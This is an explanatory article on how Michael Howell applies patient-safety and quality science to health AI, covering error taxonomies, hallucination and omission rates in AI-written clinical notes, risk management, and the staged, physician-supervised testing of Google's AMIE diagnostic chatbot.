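# Michael Howell on applying patient safety and quality science to health AI

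## Who is Michael Howell, and what did hospital safety work teach him?

Michael D. Howell is a physician and Google's chief health officer. He leads the health professionals who advise the company on products and research that affect people's health. Between 1995 and 2017 he trained and then practiced in intensive care, and for much of that time he also worked on patient safety, the study and prevention of harm that healthcare causes. He now applies that field's methods to medical artificial intelligence (AI): classifying errors, testing a system in stages, and looking for unintended effects once people use it.

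Howell came to patient safety partly by chance. Before medical school he worked at Rockwell, then the prime contractor for the space shuttle, where he studied how purchasing forms moved around the company. Later, as a hospital intern, he went to a supply room to get equipment for an emergency line into a patient's vein and found the shelves arranged by part number rather than by procedure. In Osmosis' *What AI's Rapid Progress Means for Healthcare and Health Information* (2023), he recalled that it was the same problem he had seen at Rockwell. Then his residency program randomly assigned him to an experimental rotation in quality and safety, where he learned that hospitals paid people to fix such problems. He was also angry because an obvious medical error had gravely injured a member of his family.

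In his first job after specialist training, Howell oversaw quality and safety for the nine adult intensive care units (ICUs) at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston. He later became chief quality officer of University of Chicago Medicine, where he also helped lead a joint project with Google on predicting medical events from patient records, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google Research expands healthcare team with UChicago Medicine hire*. He joined Google in October 2017. He was chief clinical officer until recently, and Google Research's *Michael D. Howell, MD MPH* lists his current title.

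Howell disclosed in *Generative artificial intelligence, patient safety and healthcare quality* (2024) that he works for Google, owns equity in its parent company, Alphabet, and receives royalties from a textbook. He therefore has a financial stake in the success of the kind of product whose safety he writes about.

### The terms of the field

Much of the vocabulary comes from a 2001 report by the Institute of Medicine, an influential US advisory body. *Crossing the Quality Chasm* describes patient safety as freedom from accidental injury, and an error as either a failure to carry out a plan as intended or the use of a wrong plan. For example, a nurse who gives the wrong dose has failed to carry out a sound plan, while a doctor who mistakes heart failure for pneumonia is following a wrong one.

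The same report set out the Six Aims. Care should be safe, effective (it follows the science and reaches the people it can help), patient-centered (it respects the patient's preferences and values), timely, efficient (it avoids waste) and equitable (its quality does not depend on a patient's gender, ethnicity, location or income). The report illustrated failures of care with the story of Ms. Martinez, a composite of several patients. She had excellent insurance and capable clinicians throughout, but her care was unsafe because for a year nobody told her or her doctor that someone had circled a possible abnormality on her mammogram. After the next abnormal scan she waited nine weeks for a surgeon, so her care was not timely either. By then the cancer was more advanced and more expensive to treat, a failure of efficiency, and nobody had given her fear much attention.

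Healthcare delivery science uses research-quality methods to learn what actually happens when hospitals deliver care. Implementation science studies how interventions that already work are adopted, adapted or lost in routine practice. One of Howell's stories from Beth Israel Deaconess illustrates both. He wanted patients with septic shock, a collapse of blood pressure caused by infection, to get antibiotics sooner. He told people to hurry, but the median time did not change. So he asked a new project manager to follow an order from the moment a doctor spoke it until the drug reached the vein. The pharmacy's approval, which staff agreed was the bottleneck, took about two minutes. The delay was in the basement, where a label printer faced the wrong way, so the pharmacy technician could not see when a label came out.

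She turned the printer ninety degrees and stocked the nine most common chemically stable antibiotics in the ICU. Howell told Osmosis that the improvement was dramatic and that she had probably saved more lives than he had in his whole career. He gave no figures, so the anecdote only illustrates a method. Measuring the delay and tracing its source is delivery science, while implementation science asks why a treatment that everyone believed in kept arriving late.

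Howell and Stevens turned this way of working into a textbook, *Understanding Healthcare Delivery Science* (2020). Its 21 chapters include one on complexity, one on standard safety tools and one on machine learning, and the first has a section on the problems of thinking too simply about healthcare. According to McGraw Hill's page for the book, US spending on research into how care is delivered equals 0.1% of the delivery system's revenue.

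Staff track a balancing measure to see whether a change has harmed something it wasn't meant to affect. A hospital that sends patients home earlier, for instance, should count how many come back. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US nonprofit, recommends balancing measures for every improvement effort, alongside measures of patients' outcomes and of whether each step in the process is working (quoted in Toma and colleagues, 2018).

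A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. In his 2024 review, Howell explained this training with the sentence that lists the Six Aims. The model is given the first word and predicts the second, then is given the second and predicts the third, so one sentence provides several exercises. The trained model can do many tasks without retraining, such as drafting a letter to a patient or a first analysis of why an accident happened, depending only on what the user asks for.

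### When something seems obviously correct

Howell stated his central lesson in *Artificial Intelligence and the Physician of Tomorrow*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Doctor's Art: "the really risky time is when something seems obviously correct." People feel little need to test an idea that nobody doubts, so it can spread into rules and quality targets before anyone has looked for harm. Among very sick patients, a few extra deaths are hard to notice. He gave three examples.

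One example is the Swan-Ganz catheter, a thin tube that doctors thread through a large vein and the right side of the heart into the artery leading to the lungs, where it measures pressures. For decades it helped define intensive care. Howell says that, empirically, the extra information was not better for patients in shock, even though it seems that it should be. The catheter exposes patients to risk and expense, and he considers it useful only in some situations. Inserting the tube always carries risk, but the measurement helps a patient only when it leads to better treatment.

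The best-documented case is tight control of blood sugar in intensive care. More patients died under it in a large trial, though lowering blood sugar to normal had seemed sensible because high blood sugar is bad for patients. The NICE-SUGAR Study Investigators (2009), in *Intensive versus conventional glucose control in critically ill patients*, randomly assigned 6,104 adults likely to need at least three days of intensive care to tight or conventional control. The target was 81 to 108 milligrams per deciliter for the tight-control group and 180 or less for the conventional group. Within 90 days, 829 of 3,010 patients in the tight-control group had died (27.5%), compared with 751 of 3,012 in the conventional group (24.9%), or about one extra death for every 38 patients. The odds of death were 14% higher under tight control (95% confidence interval, 2% to 28%). Severe low blood sugar, the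 natural balancing measure, occurred in 6.8% of the tight-control group and 0.5% of the conventional group.

Howell said that the practice, which had spread into quality measures across the United States, may have been responsible for thousands of deaths, and added, fairly, that "there's some debate about that." At the trial's rate, there would be a thousand extra deaths for about every 38,000 patients treated this tightly. It is quite possible that this many were treated in the United States, but that depends on how many hospitals really held patients in so narrow a range, and the lower end of the confidence interval is close to no effect. The American College of Cardiology's *Normoglycemia in Intensive Care Evaluation–Survival Using Glucose Algorithm Regulation* (2013) lists low glucose, the insulin, and episodes of severe low blood sugar as possible causes of the harm. Only a fifth of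 the patients had a previous diagnosis of diabetes, so the finding covers critically ill people in general, not just the diabetic patients Howell described.

Wiki Journal Club's *NICE-SUGAR* recounts that a 2001 trial in Leuven, Belgium, found fewer deaths with tight control among mostly surgical ICU patients. The same center failed to reproduce the benefit in medical ICU patients in 2006. This makes the case more awkward, but arguably more useful, than one in which nobody had tested the idea. Hospitals had a good trial supporting an idea that already sounded right, but it came from one center and mostly one kind of patient. In NICE-SUGAR, the estimated harm was larger among surgical patients than medical patients, although the difference was not statistically significant.

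Howell's remaining case is the campaign to treat pain as the "fifth vital sign", which asked clinicians to check it as routinely as pulse, temperature, breathing and blood pressure, and to give medication to make it go away. He linked the campaign to the opioid epidemic. This is his least well-supported example, because he cited no trial and the epidemic had too many causes for anyone to isolate the effect of a single hospital policy. But it does show that harm can appear far from the original change. Pain scores recorded on a ward would have improved, while addiction developed months later in people who had gone home.

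### Variation, and systems that answer back

Although plausible ideas often fail, Howell lets doctors depart from protocols when they have a reason. He told his faculty in Chicago that clinicians should agree on how they will treat reasonably common problems and write it down. They can depart from the agreement because of a patient's characteristics or a family's needs, but should add a sentence saying why. In his view, care should vary as much as patients' needs require, but not because a patient happened to see a different doctor, or the same doctor on Thursday instead of Tuesday.

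Howell told The Doctor's Art that every protocol is "always wrong for this specific patient and is best on average." But he argues that much of the variation in medicine has nothing to do with the patient, and that it is very high even within one physician's practice, though he gave no figure in the interview. Collecting written reasons for departing from a protocol also helps a hospital tell a sensible exception from a habit and see when the protocol itself needs changing.

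This rests on his view of healthcare as a complex adaptive system. In *Redesigning Health Care with Insights from the Science of Complex Adaptive Systems*, an appendix to the Institute of Medicine's report, Plsek (2001) defines such a system as a collection of individual agents who are free to act in ways that are not always predictable, and whose actions change the context for one another. Nurses, patients and pharmacists learn, work around obstacles and respond to each other, so their behavior is harder to predict than that of a thermostat wired to a fan. As a result, small changes can have large effects and large programs can have almost none. Plsek concludes that the only way to know what such a system will do is to observe it.

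Howell accepts that forecasts of a complex system, such as the weather, can be broadly right even when they get details wrong. He also thinks detailed plans work well for some tasks. His example is routine gallbladder surgery, where the team knows what leads to a good outcome and agrees on how to get it. In such cases, he writes, it makes sense to specify behavior and reduce variation. His rule for common conditions fits that part of medicine best and is less useful where clinicians have neither good evidence nor agreement.

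Crowding in one part of a hospital can harm patients in another. When staff cannot discharge patients from the wards, the emergency department cannot send new ones up, and very sick people accumulate in the waiting room. Howell has described giving cardiopulmonary resuscitation there. A manager looking only at the wards would miss the danger in the waiting room. Howell therefore insists that anyone who changes such a system use balancing measures to check for unintended effects. He credits the idea to Don Berwick, a leader of the healthcare quality movement, and applies the same reasoning to AI after its release.

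### One of his own studies, and a failure

Rapid response systems are a good test of this because they too seem obviously correct. Patients on ordinary wards often show warning signs before their hearts stop, so a hospital should send help when the signs appear. Laws and regulations already required many hospitals to have such a system, although nobody knew how much staff it needed. Howell, Ngo, Folcarelli and colleagues (2012) evaluated a low-cost version in *Sustained effectiveness of a primary-team-based rapid response system*. When a patient's vital signs crossed preset limits, or a nurse was markedly worried, the hospital called the patient's usual doctors and nurses to the bedside instead of a specialist critical care team.

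The study was an interrupted time series that compared outcomes before and after the change, across 171,341 consecutive adult admissions over 59 months. Unexpected deaths fell from 0.09% of admissions to 0.02%. The odds of an unexpected death were 80% lower after adjustment for differences between patients, and the risk was still 65% lower in an analysis that also allowed for trends over time. Overall hospital mortality went from 2.1% to 1.9%, a change that was not statistically significant before or after adjustment.

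Unexpected deaths fell by about 7 per 10,000 admissions, when total deaths were around 200 per 10,000. Even if the system prevented all 7, overall mortality would have fallen by only some 3%, too little for this study to detect reliably. Staff may instead have become better at recognizing and recording that a patient was dying, which would have moved some deaths from "unexpected" to "expected" without saving any lives. Because the study was not randomized, it cannot rule this out.

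Research elsewhere gives reason for caution. *Impact of a Local Low-Cost Ward-Based Response System*, a Canadian study of a similar design, found fewer cardiac arrest calls and fewer transfers to intensive care, but no fall in overall mortality. *Comparison of Hospital-Wide Code Rates and Mortality* covered more than 40,000 patients at a hospital with a rapid response team and found no difference in either measure. It also cites MERIT, a large randomized trial across many hospitals, which found that such teams did not reduce cardiac arrest calls. Howell's result is encouraging for one hospital, but the general case for rapid response is less certain than the regulations suggest.

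His first attempt at machine learning, around 2010, went worse. He supervised two doctoral students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who tried to train neural networks, models that learn patterns from examples, on complete electronic health records. He told The Doctor's Art that the experience was so bad he shut down machine learning work in his lab for five years. He now partly blames the timing, since the advances that made neural networks practical came in 2011 and 2012.

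He changed his mind after seeing evidence that the method had begun to work on healthcare data. Google Research lists him as a coauthor of *Scalable and accurate deep learning for electronic health records* (2018), in which Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues trained models on the records of 216,221 adults at two US academic medical centers. The models scored 0.93 to 0.94 for predicting deaths in hospital and 0.75 to 0.76 for predicting unplanned readmission within 30 days, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. The predictions were about past patients, so the study could not show whether patients would do better if doctors saw them. In the 2025 interview, Howell called repeated randomized trials core to modern medicine and said he did not think AI was different.

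## How can the errors of medical AI be classified and controlled?

Howell starts with how a system learned, because that affects which errors to look for. *Three Epochs of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2024), by Howell and his Google colleagues Corrado and DeSalvo, divides the history of medical AI into three periods. AI 1.0 covers rules written by people and probabilistic models. AI 2.0 is deep learning, in which a model learns a single task, usually classification or prediction, from examples labeled with the right answer. AI 3.0 covers foundation models, which are general-purpose models that include LLMs.

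In slides from July 2024, *the history of artificial intelligence … and diagnosis?*, Howell (2024) illustrates AI 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 with the problem of telling a puppy from a muffin. In AI 1.0, a programmer lists features such as four legs, two ears, a tail and fur, which a puppy has and a muffin lacks. In AI 2.0, the developer supplies labeled photographs, and the model returns something like "99% muffin". In AI 3.0, the model has been trained on a huge number of documents, and the user asks it to explain the difference.

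Each type of AI fails in ways that follow from how it works. Written rules fail on cases nobody thought of, such as a three-legged dog. A classifier with only two categories, puppy and muffin, has to divide its answer between them even when the picture shows a shoe. A generative model can invent details, such as a muffin's ears, and describe them fluently.

The scheme is admittedly rough, and errors from different periods can look alike. Howell's slides quote a 1982 evaluation of INTERNIST-I, an early diagnostic program, which found that the program sometimes attributed findings to the wrong cause. LLMs that write clinical notes do this too, but the error is fixed differently. A programmer can look for the faulty rule in an old program, but an LLM has no such rule, so its developers change the instructions or the training and then count the errors again.

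### The risks in Howell's review

Howell's 2024 review lists bias first. Bias can come from the training data, from models that repeat sexist or racist misconceptions, from design faults, or from uneven performance among people the training data did not represent. Howell adds that generative AI may create new vulnerabilities because people use it in so many situations. A developer can test an eye-scan classifier by comparing its answers with known diagnoses, separately for each group of patients. Software that drafts letters, summarizes records and answers questions has no single set of right answers to test it against, and it could be fair to patients in one task and unfair in another.

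His other main concern is hallucination, output that the source material or the facts do not support. He mentions invented journal references and legal precedents that an LLM made up for a court filing. He says this happens because these models predict plausible next words, and a reference can look plausible without existing.

Some of Howell's technical account is now out of date. He wrote that a model asked to add 13,257 and 23,123 will often return a wrong five-digit number, but leading models now get such sums right, with or without a calculator. He also wrote that basic models do not look things up. That is still true of a model on its own, but many products now search before they answer. He foresaw both changes in the review.

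Howell's explanation of how models represent words relies on word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed position in a mathematical space. Modern LLMs adjust each word's representation to the surrounding words, so "discharge" from a hospital and "discharge" from a wound are represented differently. Next-word prediction is also only the first stage of training. Developers then train models with human feedback and on tasks with checkable answers. Models still hallucinate despite these improvements, so Howell's warning still applies even though his explanation is partly outdated.

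### Risk management, step by step

Obika, Kelly and colleagues (2024) moved from naming risks to controlling them in *Safety principles for medical summarization using generative AI*. The paper, which lists Howell last of 13 authors, uses medical summarization as its example and MedLM, a Google language model for healthcare, as its case study. It proposes building on existing standards and guidance while developing new approaches suited to LLMs. The summary published with the paper describes risk management as essential to protecting patients during MedLM's development, but this is Google's assessment of its own process, and the abstract gives no error counts to support it. Google has since withdrawn MedLM. A reply to arthurbrenno in *Using MedLM with google-genai lib*, on the company's cloud forum, gave September 29, 2025 as the end of access.

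The abstract does not name a standard, but the usual one for medical devices is ISO 14971. Under this standard (ISO, 2019), the manufacturer starts with the device's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer then lists hazards, which are possible sources of harm, and estimates the risk from each based on the severity and likelihood of the harm. If a risk is unacceptable, the manufacturer adds controls and assesses the risk that remains. Companion guidance from ISO applies the same process to machine learning, but BSI's *Medical devices guidance on the application of ISO 14971* states that this guidance does not cover devices that use LLMs or generative AI. Developers of those devices must work out much of how to apply the general standard themselves.

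*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) did this for one use, turning the transcript of a primary care consultation into a clinical note. Howell had no part in the study or its error taxonomy, the fixed set of categories used to sort errors. The study was independent of Google, but all its authors worked for Tortus AI, which develops note-writing software, and two of them scored the safety impact of the errors.

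The team ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, changing the instructions or the workflow between them. The model was a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and most of the consultations were mock ones. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They sorted hallucinations into four types:

- **Fabrication:** the note contains information that is absent from the transcript (82 of 191 hallucinations).
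- **Negation:** the note denies a clinically relevant fact (56).
- **Contextual:** the note mixes unrelated topics (33).
- **Causality:** the note gives a cause for a condition without support from the transcript (20).

An omission was relevant information missing from the note. The doctors called any error "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
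|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Errors per 100 notes | 42 | 380 |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The two percentages have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable. Omissions look a little over twice as common as hallucinations, but there were nine times as many per note. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination is more likely than an omission to be major, which is true. But major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one, so a hospital that looked only for invented facts would miss most of the dangerous errors. (The gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because speakers often spread one fact over several sentences, and each missing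 sentence counted.)

Even a hallucination rate of 1.47% can produce many errors across a clinic's workload. One hundred notes of 50 sentences each would be expected to contain about 74 hallucinated sentences, around 32 of them major. These could fall in fewer than 74 notes, since one note can contain several. The table shows 42 per 100 notes because the study's notes were shorter, averaging 29 sentences.

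The 1.47% rate is also an average over very different setups, one of which used notes written by clinicians. A single failed experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The rate is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often AI notes in general, or even GPT-4's, contain errors.

### Why counting errors isn't enough

After sorting the errors, the team rated the major ones on a separate scale of harm, from minor (such as a brief injury or inconvenience to one patient) to catastrophic (such as the deaths of several patients). "Major" has a much stricter meaning on this scale, where one patient's death is rated major. Likelihood has five bands, from under 1% to over 90%. A grid combines harm and likelihood into a level of risk.

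Suppose a tool puts a sentence under the wrong heading in one note out of 10, and in one note out of 1,000 it reverses an allergy, so that a patient who is allergic to penicillin appears not to be. In 100,000 notes, it would misplace 10,000 sentences and reverse 100 allergies. If a reversed allergy is 1,000 times as harmful as a misplaced sentence, the reversed allergies carry ten times the total risk despite being 100 times rarer. The figure of 1,000 is invented, but the reversed allergies carry more total risk for any figure above 100.

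Average scores can conceal such errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. The physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 drafts. Each draft started with 4 points and lost 0.2 points per error for each step of severity, so five of the mildest errors lowered the score as much as one of the most severe. The median score was 4.0, yet 19 of the rated drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One wrongly added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

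The pilot supports part of the pattern in the table. Omissions were more common than hallucinations (18% of drafts compared with 11.5%), but a smaller share of them were serious. Nine drafts had a serious hallucination and seven had a serious omission, a difference too small to show which is the bigger danger. The physicians were judging drafts of their own visits, typically about four hours later, and may have forgotten some of what the drafts left out.

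Likelihood is harder to estimate than severity when errors are rare. In an experiment of 25 notes, one faulty note is an error rate of 4%, so the result can fall in the grid's lowest band, under 1%, only if none of the notes has an error. Even then, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11% of notes (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). A test this small can expose a bad setup, but it can't show that a severe error is rare enough to accept.

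### Do the controls work?

Asgari and colleagues tried to control errors mainly by changing the wording of the model's instructions. An early version told the model that every decision was a matter of life or death. A later one dropped that line and added specific rules, such as always recording whether the patient has drug allergies and including important negative findings. Across 25 notes, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. The two versions differed in several ways, so it isn't clear which change helped.

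Another control made the notes much worse. The team had the model extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing, which seems a sensible way to keep the note accurate. Compared with the early version above, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. Howell's warning about ideas that seem obviously correct also applies to safety measures, which is why the final step is to reassess risk after adding a control. The team reassessed the risk in this case and rejected the change.

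Of the two best setups, one still produced 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions in 25 notes, and the other produced 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. The team compared successive instructions on the same transcripts, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new patients. The team describes its results as better than human error rates, citing earlier research that found an average of 1 error and 4 omissions in notes written by people. That comparison is weak because different reviewers counted errors in different notes. In the team's own experiment, clinicians hallucinated slightly more than the model but omitted less.

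Controlling most of the remaining risk then falls to the doctor who checks the draft. At Davis, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 of 960 drafts unchanged. Two-thirds of the rated drafts had no reported problem, so light editing doesn't prove carelessness. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, so "a doctor reviews every note" can describe very different amounts of checking. A hospital that relies on this review to control errors should measure how many planted or known errors its doctors catch.

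### When the use isn't fixed

The sequence depends on its first step, defining the intended use. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) argue in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* that an LLM has no stable intended use, even after a developer has adapted it to medicine. They examine the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which requires manufacturers to state a device's intended use.

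They imagine an LLM that helps general practitioners decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. The manufacturer intends it for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms. Then a doctor uploads an X-ray and asks the model to rule out a lung abscess. When the model answers, the product in practice covers other lung diseases, although the manufacturer has neither changed the software nor assessed that use.

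The later steps are also harder. When manufacturers can't estimate how often a new kind of failure will happen, they may have to rank it by severity alone. If they assume the worst possible result for every hallucination, the whole system looks unreliable, but if they assume mild results, they accept errors they can't predict. Controls are also incomplete. Human reviewers can train a model to avoid plainly false statements, but a medically accurate description of pneumonia is still wrong if the patient doesn't have it.

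The best reply is to assess each use separately, rather than the model. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* takes this approach, advising organizations to define the use, the accountable user, the patient population, the clinical risk and the degree of autonomy before deployment. The note-writing study shows that this can be done. GPT-4 could have done thousands of other things, but the team fixed the input, the instructions and the kind of output, and then counted errors. The doctors' fees were not prohibitive either. At £5 a note, two reviewers for each of 450 notes would come to £4,500, excluding senior clinicians' time and the software.

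This reply works well for a product that does one job with fixed instructions, but much less well for an open chat box, where the user chooses the job. A manufacturer can block some requests but cannot assess every question a doctor might type. Even within one job, the experiments showed that changing the instructions can multiply the errors, so an assessment applies only to the setup tested. Monitoring after release should track changes to that setup. Separate assessments can also miss errors that pass from one use to another, as when one tool invents a diagnosis in a note and another repeats it in a referral letter.

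Onitiu and colleagues would also keep risk management. To complement its existing steps, they propose that manufacturers "walk backward" by first exploring what the model can do on a type of task, then identifying the users, uses and hazards that follow, and only then settling the intended use. This is a sensible way to discover foreseeable misuse, but someone still has to draw a boundary and stop people from using the product outside it.

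### How rarely researchers analyze safety

Most research on medical summarization has not reached even the first of these difficulties. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies published up to June 2024. Only one analyzed risks to patient safety, and six sorted the models' errors into categories. Ten relied entirely on automated scores, which mostly measure how closely a summary's wording matches a reference text. Half used records from a public database of intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, where Howell once oversaw quality in the ICUs. Researchers find these records convenient but can learn little from them about ordinary clinics.

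The search ended before the note-writing study came out, and practice may have improved since. Broader reviews are only somewhat encouraging. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) covered 247 studies of health LLMs found in a January 2025 search. About 58% measured accuracy, while 8% reported a measure that the reviewers classed as managing high-risk uses. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) found that 211 of 216 publications from 2023 to 2025 cited no reporting standard, which makes it harder for a hospital to check or compare their results. None of the 30 summarization studies reported assessing bias, the risk that Howell listed first.

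## How much testing should come before wider use?

Howell favors staged deployment, which means widening a system's use step by step and using the evidence from each step to decide whether to take the next. He described this approach in a 2026 interview with Modern Healthcare, according to the American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI*. He said Google aspires to a "safe testing harness" and to evidence on where AI works and where it doesn't. In engineering, a test harness lets people run a system under controlled conditions and observe the results. Howell had used the phrase in 2025 on The Doctor's Art, where he said that finding a safe one for medical AI was tricky.

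His main example is the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), Google's research system for diagnostic conversations. Testing began with licensing-exam questions, then moved to actors playing patients, and then to real patients with physicians watching. The next step is a nationwide randomized trial.

### Exams and actors

The exam stage is over, since Google's AI reached a passing standard several years ago. Exam questions supply the relevant facts, so a pass shows that a model has medical knowledge, but not that it can get those facts from a worried person who may not mention chest pain until the end of the conversation. Exams are still useful for rejecting weak models because they cost little to run and can't hurt anyone.

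For the second stage, Google used a test from medical schools, the objective structured clinical examination. An actor learns the script for a condition such as lupus or heart failure, and a student interviews the actor and makes a plan. Google's team randomly assigned actors to a text chat with either AMIE or a board-certified primary care doctor. Specialists graded the diagnoses, and the actors graded qualities such as empathy. Howell told The Doctor's Art that AMIE was more accurate than the doctors and scored higher on about seven of the eight qualities, which upset him.

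This was a real comparison, and a mistake in it could not injure anyone. But the doctors had to type, which is not how they usually see patients, and a scriptwriter had chosen the answer to every case in advance. More recent simulations also use cases with preset answers. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, followed simulated patients over several visits. AMIE's plans were non-inferior to those of primary care doctors (no worse by more than a set margin), and the doctors did better in no area. With real patients, doctors did better in at least one area.

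### A hundred patients in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess, Howell's former hospital, between April and November 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work, and many of the authors are Google employees. Howell is not an author but is thanked in the acknowledgments for his support. In October, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced that *The Lancet* had published the study.

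Every patient in the study used AMIE, so there was no comparison group. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took a history, summarized it for the patient to correct, and offered possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen, and had to interrupt in any of four situations:

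- there was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else;
- the interaction with the AI was causing the patient significant emotional distress;
- the physician saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation;
- the patient asked to stop.

The study also included a smaller first stage. After the first ten patients, the team paused recruitment, reviewed all the data, and continued without changing the protocol.

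The team excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or needed emergency care. Participants also had to be established patients at the clinic, have English as their primary language, and own a laptop or desktop computer. They were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. The screening still missed two people whose pregnancy-related or mental health concerns emerged during the chat because, unlike actors with a script, they wanted to talk about something other than the reason on their chart.

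The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 140 patients agreed by phone to take part. Of those, 120 completed the consent form, 114 started a chat, 100 finished it, and 98 went on to see their doctor. The American Hospital Association reports that 120 patients chatted with the AI, but that may be the number who completed the consent form. A copy of the trial's registry entry, Tundra Space's *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting*, gives 100, the number who finished a chat.

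No supervisor had to stop a chat. Howell told Modern Healthcare that the results "were quite good", which is a fair description of the diagnostic results. Eight weeks after each visit, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's chart and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 of 98 cases (90%). The top three included it in 75% of cases, and the first choice was right in 56%.

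The 90% figure depends partly on clinicians' judgments that AMIE may have influenced. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the team scored AMIE against a clinician's judgment, and many of those clinicians had read AMIE's list before the visit. AMIE's accuracy was slightly higher in these cases, though the difference was not statistically significant.

AMIE also wrote management plans, which the team kept from patients and their doctors and used only for research. Other physicians compared these with the doctors' plans without being told which was which. Their ratings showed no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors had an advantage, since they could examine the patient, read the medical record and consult AMIE's transcript. The blinding was also only partial. The raters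 guessed who had written what in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, or about 70% of their guesses. With only 98 patients, the lack of a significant difference in safety does not show that the plans were equally safe.

### What no stops in 100 conversations can show

Suppose that 3% of conversations really needed stopping. Each conversation would then have a 97% chance of going smoothly, and the chance of 100 smooth ones in a row would be 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times, or just under 5%. A true rate of about 3% is therefore the highest that still fits the result at the usual 95% confidence level. The same calculation gives the limit for studies of other sizes:

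| Conversations with no stops | Highest true rate that still fits |
|---|---|
| 10 (the pilot) | 26% |
| 100 (the whole study) | 3% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If all 1,452 urgent care visits had begun with a chat, a 3% rate would have meant about 44 stops. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would have meant one or two, which a clinic might find acceptable. Ruling out a higher rate than that takes about 3,000 conversations without a stop, or roughly 4,700 if there is one stop. A system that needed stopping once in every 1,000 conversations would have a 90% chance of getting through a study of this size without a stop.

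These limits apply only to similar patients in similar conditions. Brodeur and colleagues point out that the patients knew a physician was watching, which may have made them less likely to challenge the chatbot with things they had read online. None of the patients needed to go to an emergency department, so the study could not test whether AMIE would send the right people there.

The number of stopped chats also doesn't measure the number of errors, because supervisors could leave less urgent errors until the end. They held a debrief with each patient straight after the chat, with instructions to correct any mistakes or hallucinations. The preprint describes three occasions when a supervisor stepped in without stopping the chat. In the first, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency. In the second, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care,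 and in the third, corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that, in the *Lancet* version, supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats, and mentions one made-up statement.

Other errors are invisible to someone watching a chat. In 10 of 98 cases, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses did not include the final one, but none of these omissions led anyone to stop the chat because nobody knew the diagnosis yet. Reviewers later judged that AMIE had taken an inadequate family history in four cases and past medical history in two.

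The study therefore tested AMIE together with a physician who watched throughout and dealt with any problems afterwards. That is a sensible safeguard for a first trial in patients, but it takes up a doctor's time for every conversation, so no health system could staff it at scale. The riskiest step will be removing the supervisor, and the study offers little evidence about that. A cautious next stage would have physicians review transcripts soon after each chat, and compare what they catch with what live supervisors catch.

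### The randomized trial

The Boston study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether patients did better with AMIE than they would have without it. The next study should be able to, because it will compare the AI with standard clinical practice, recruiting consenting patients across the country. Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced it in February with Included Health, a US telemedicine provider. At the time it still needed approval from an ethics board. Google Research has since described the study as approved, but neither partner appears to have announced enrollment figures or results.

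A Chinese trial shows what such a comparison can add. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* reports a study that randomly assigned 2,138 people at two centers to see a specialist with or without first using PreA, a chatbot that takes a history and writes a referral report. Patients who used PreA on their own had consultations averaging 3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it, and found communication easier. But they also spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, so their total time went up. Specialists judged the AI's reports more helpful than the control reports, but this is weak evidence because the control reports contained only age and sex.

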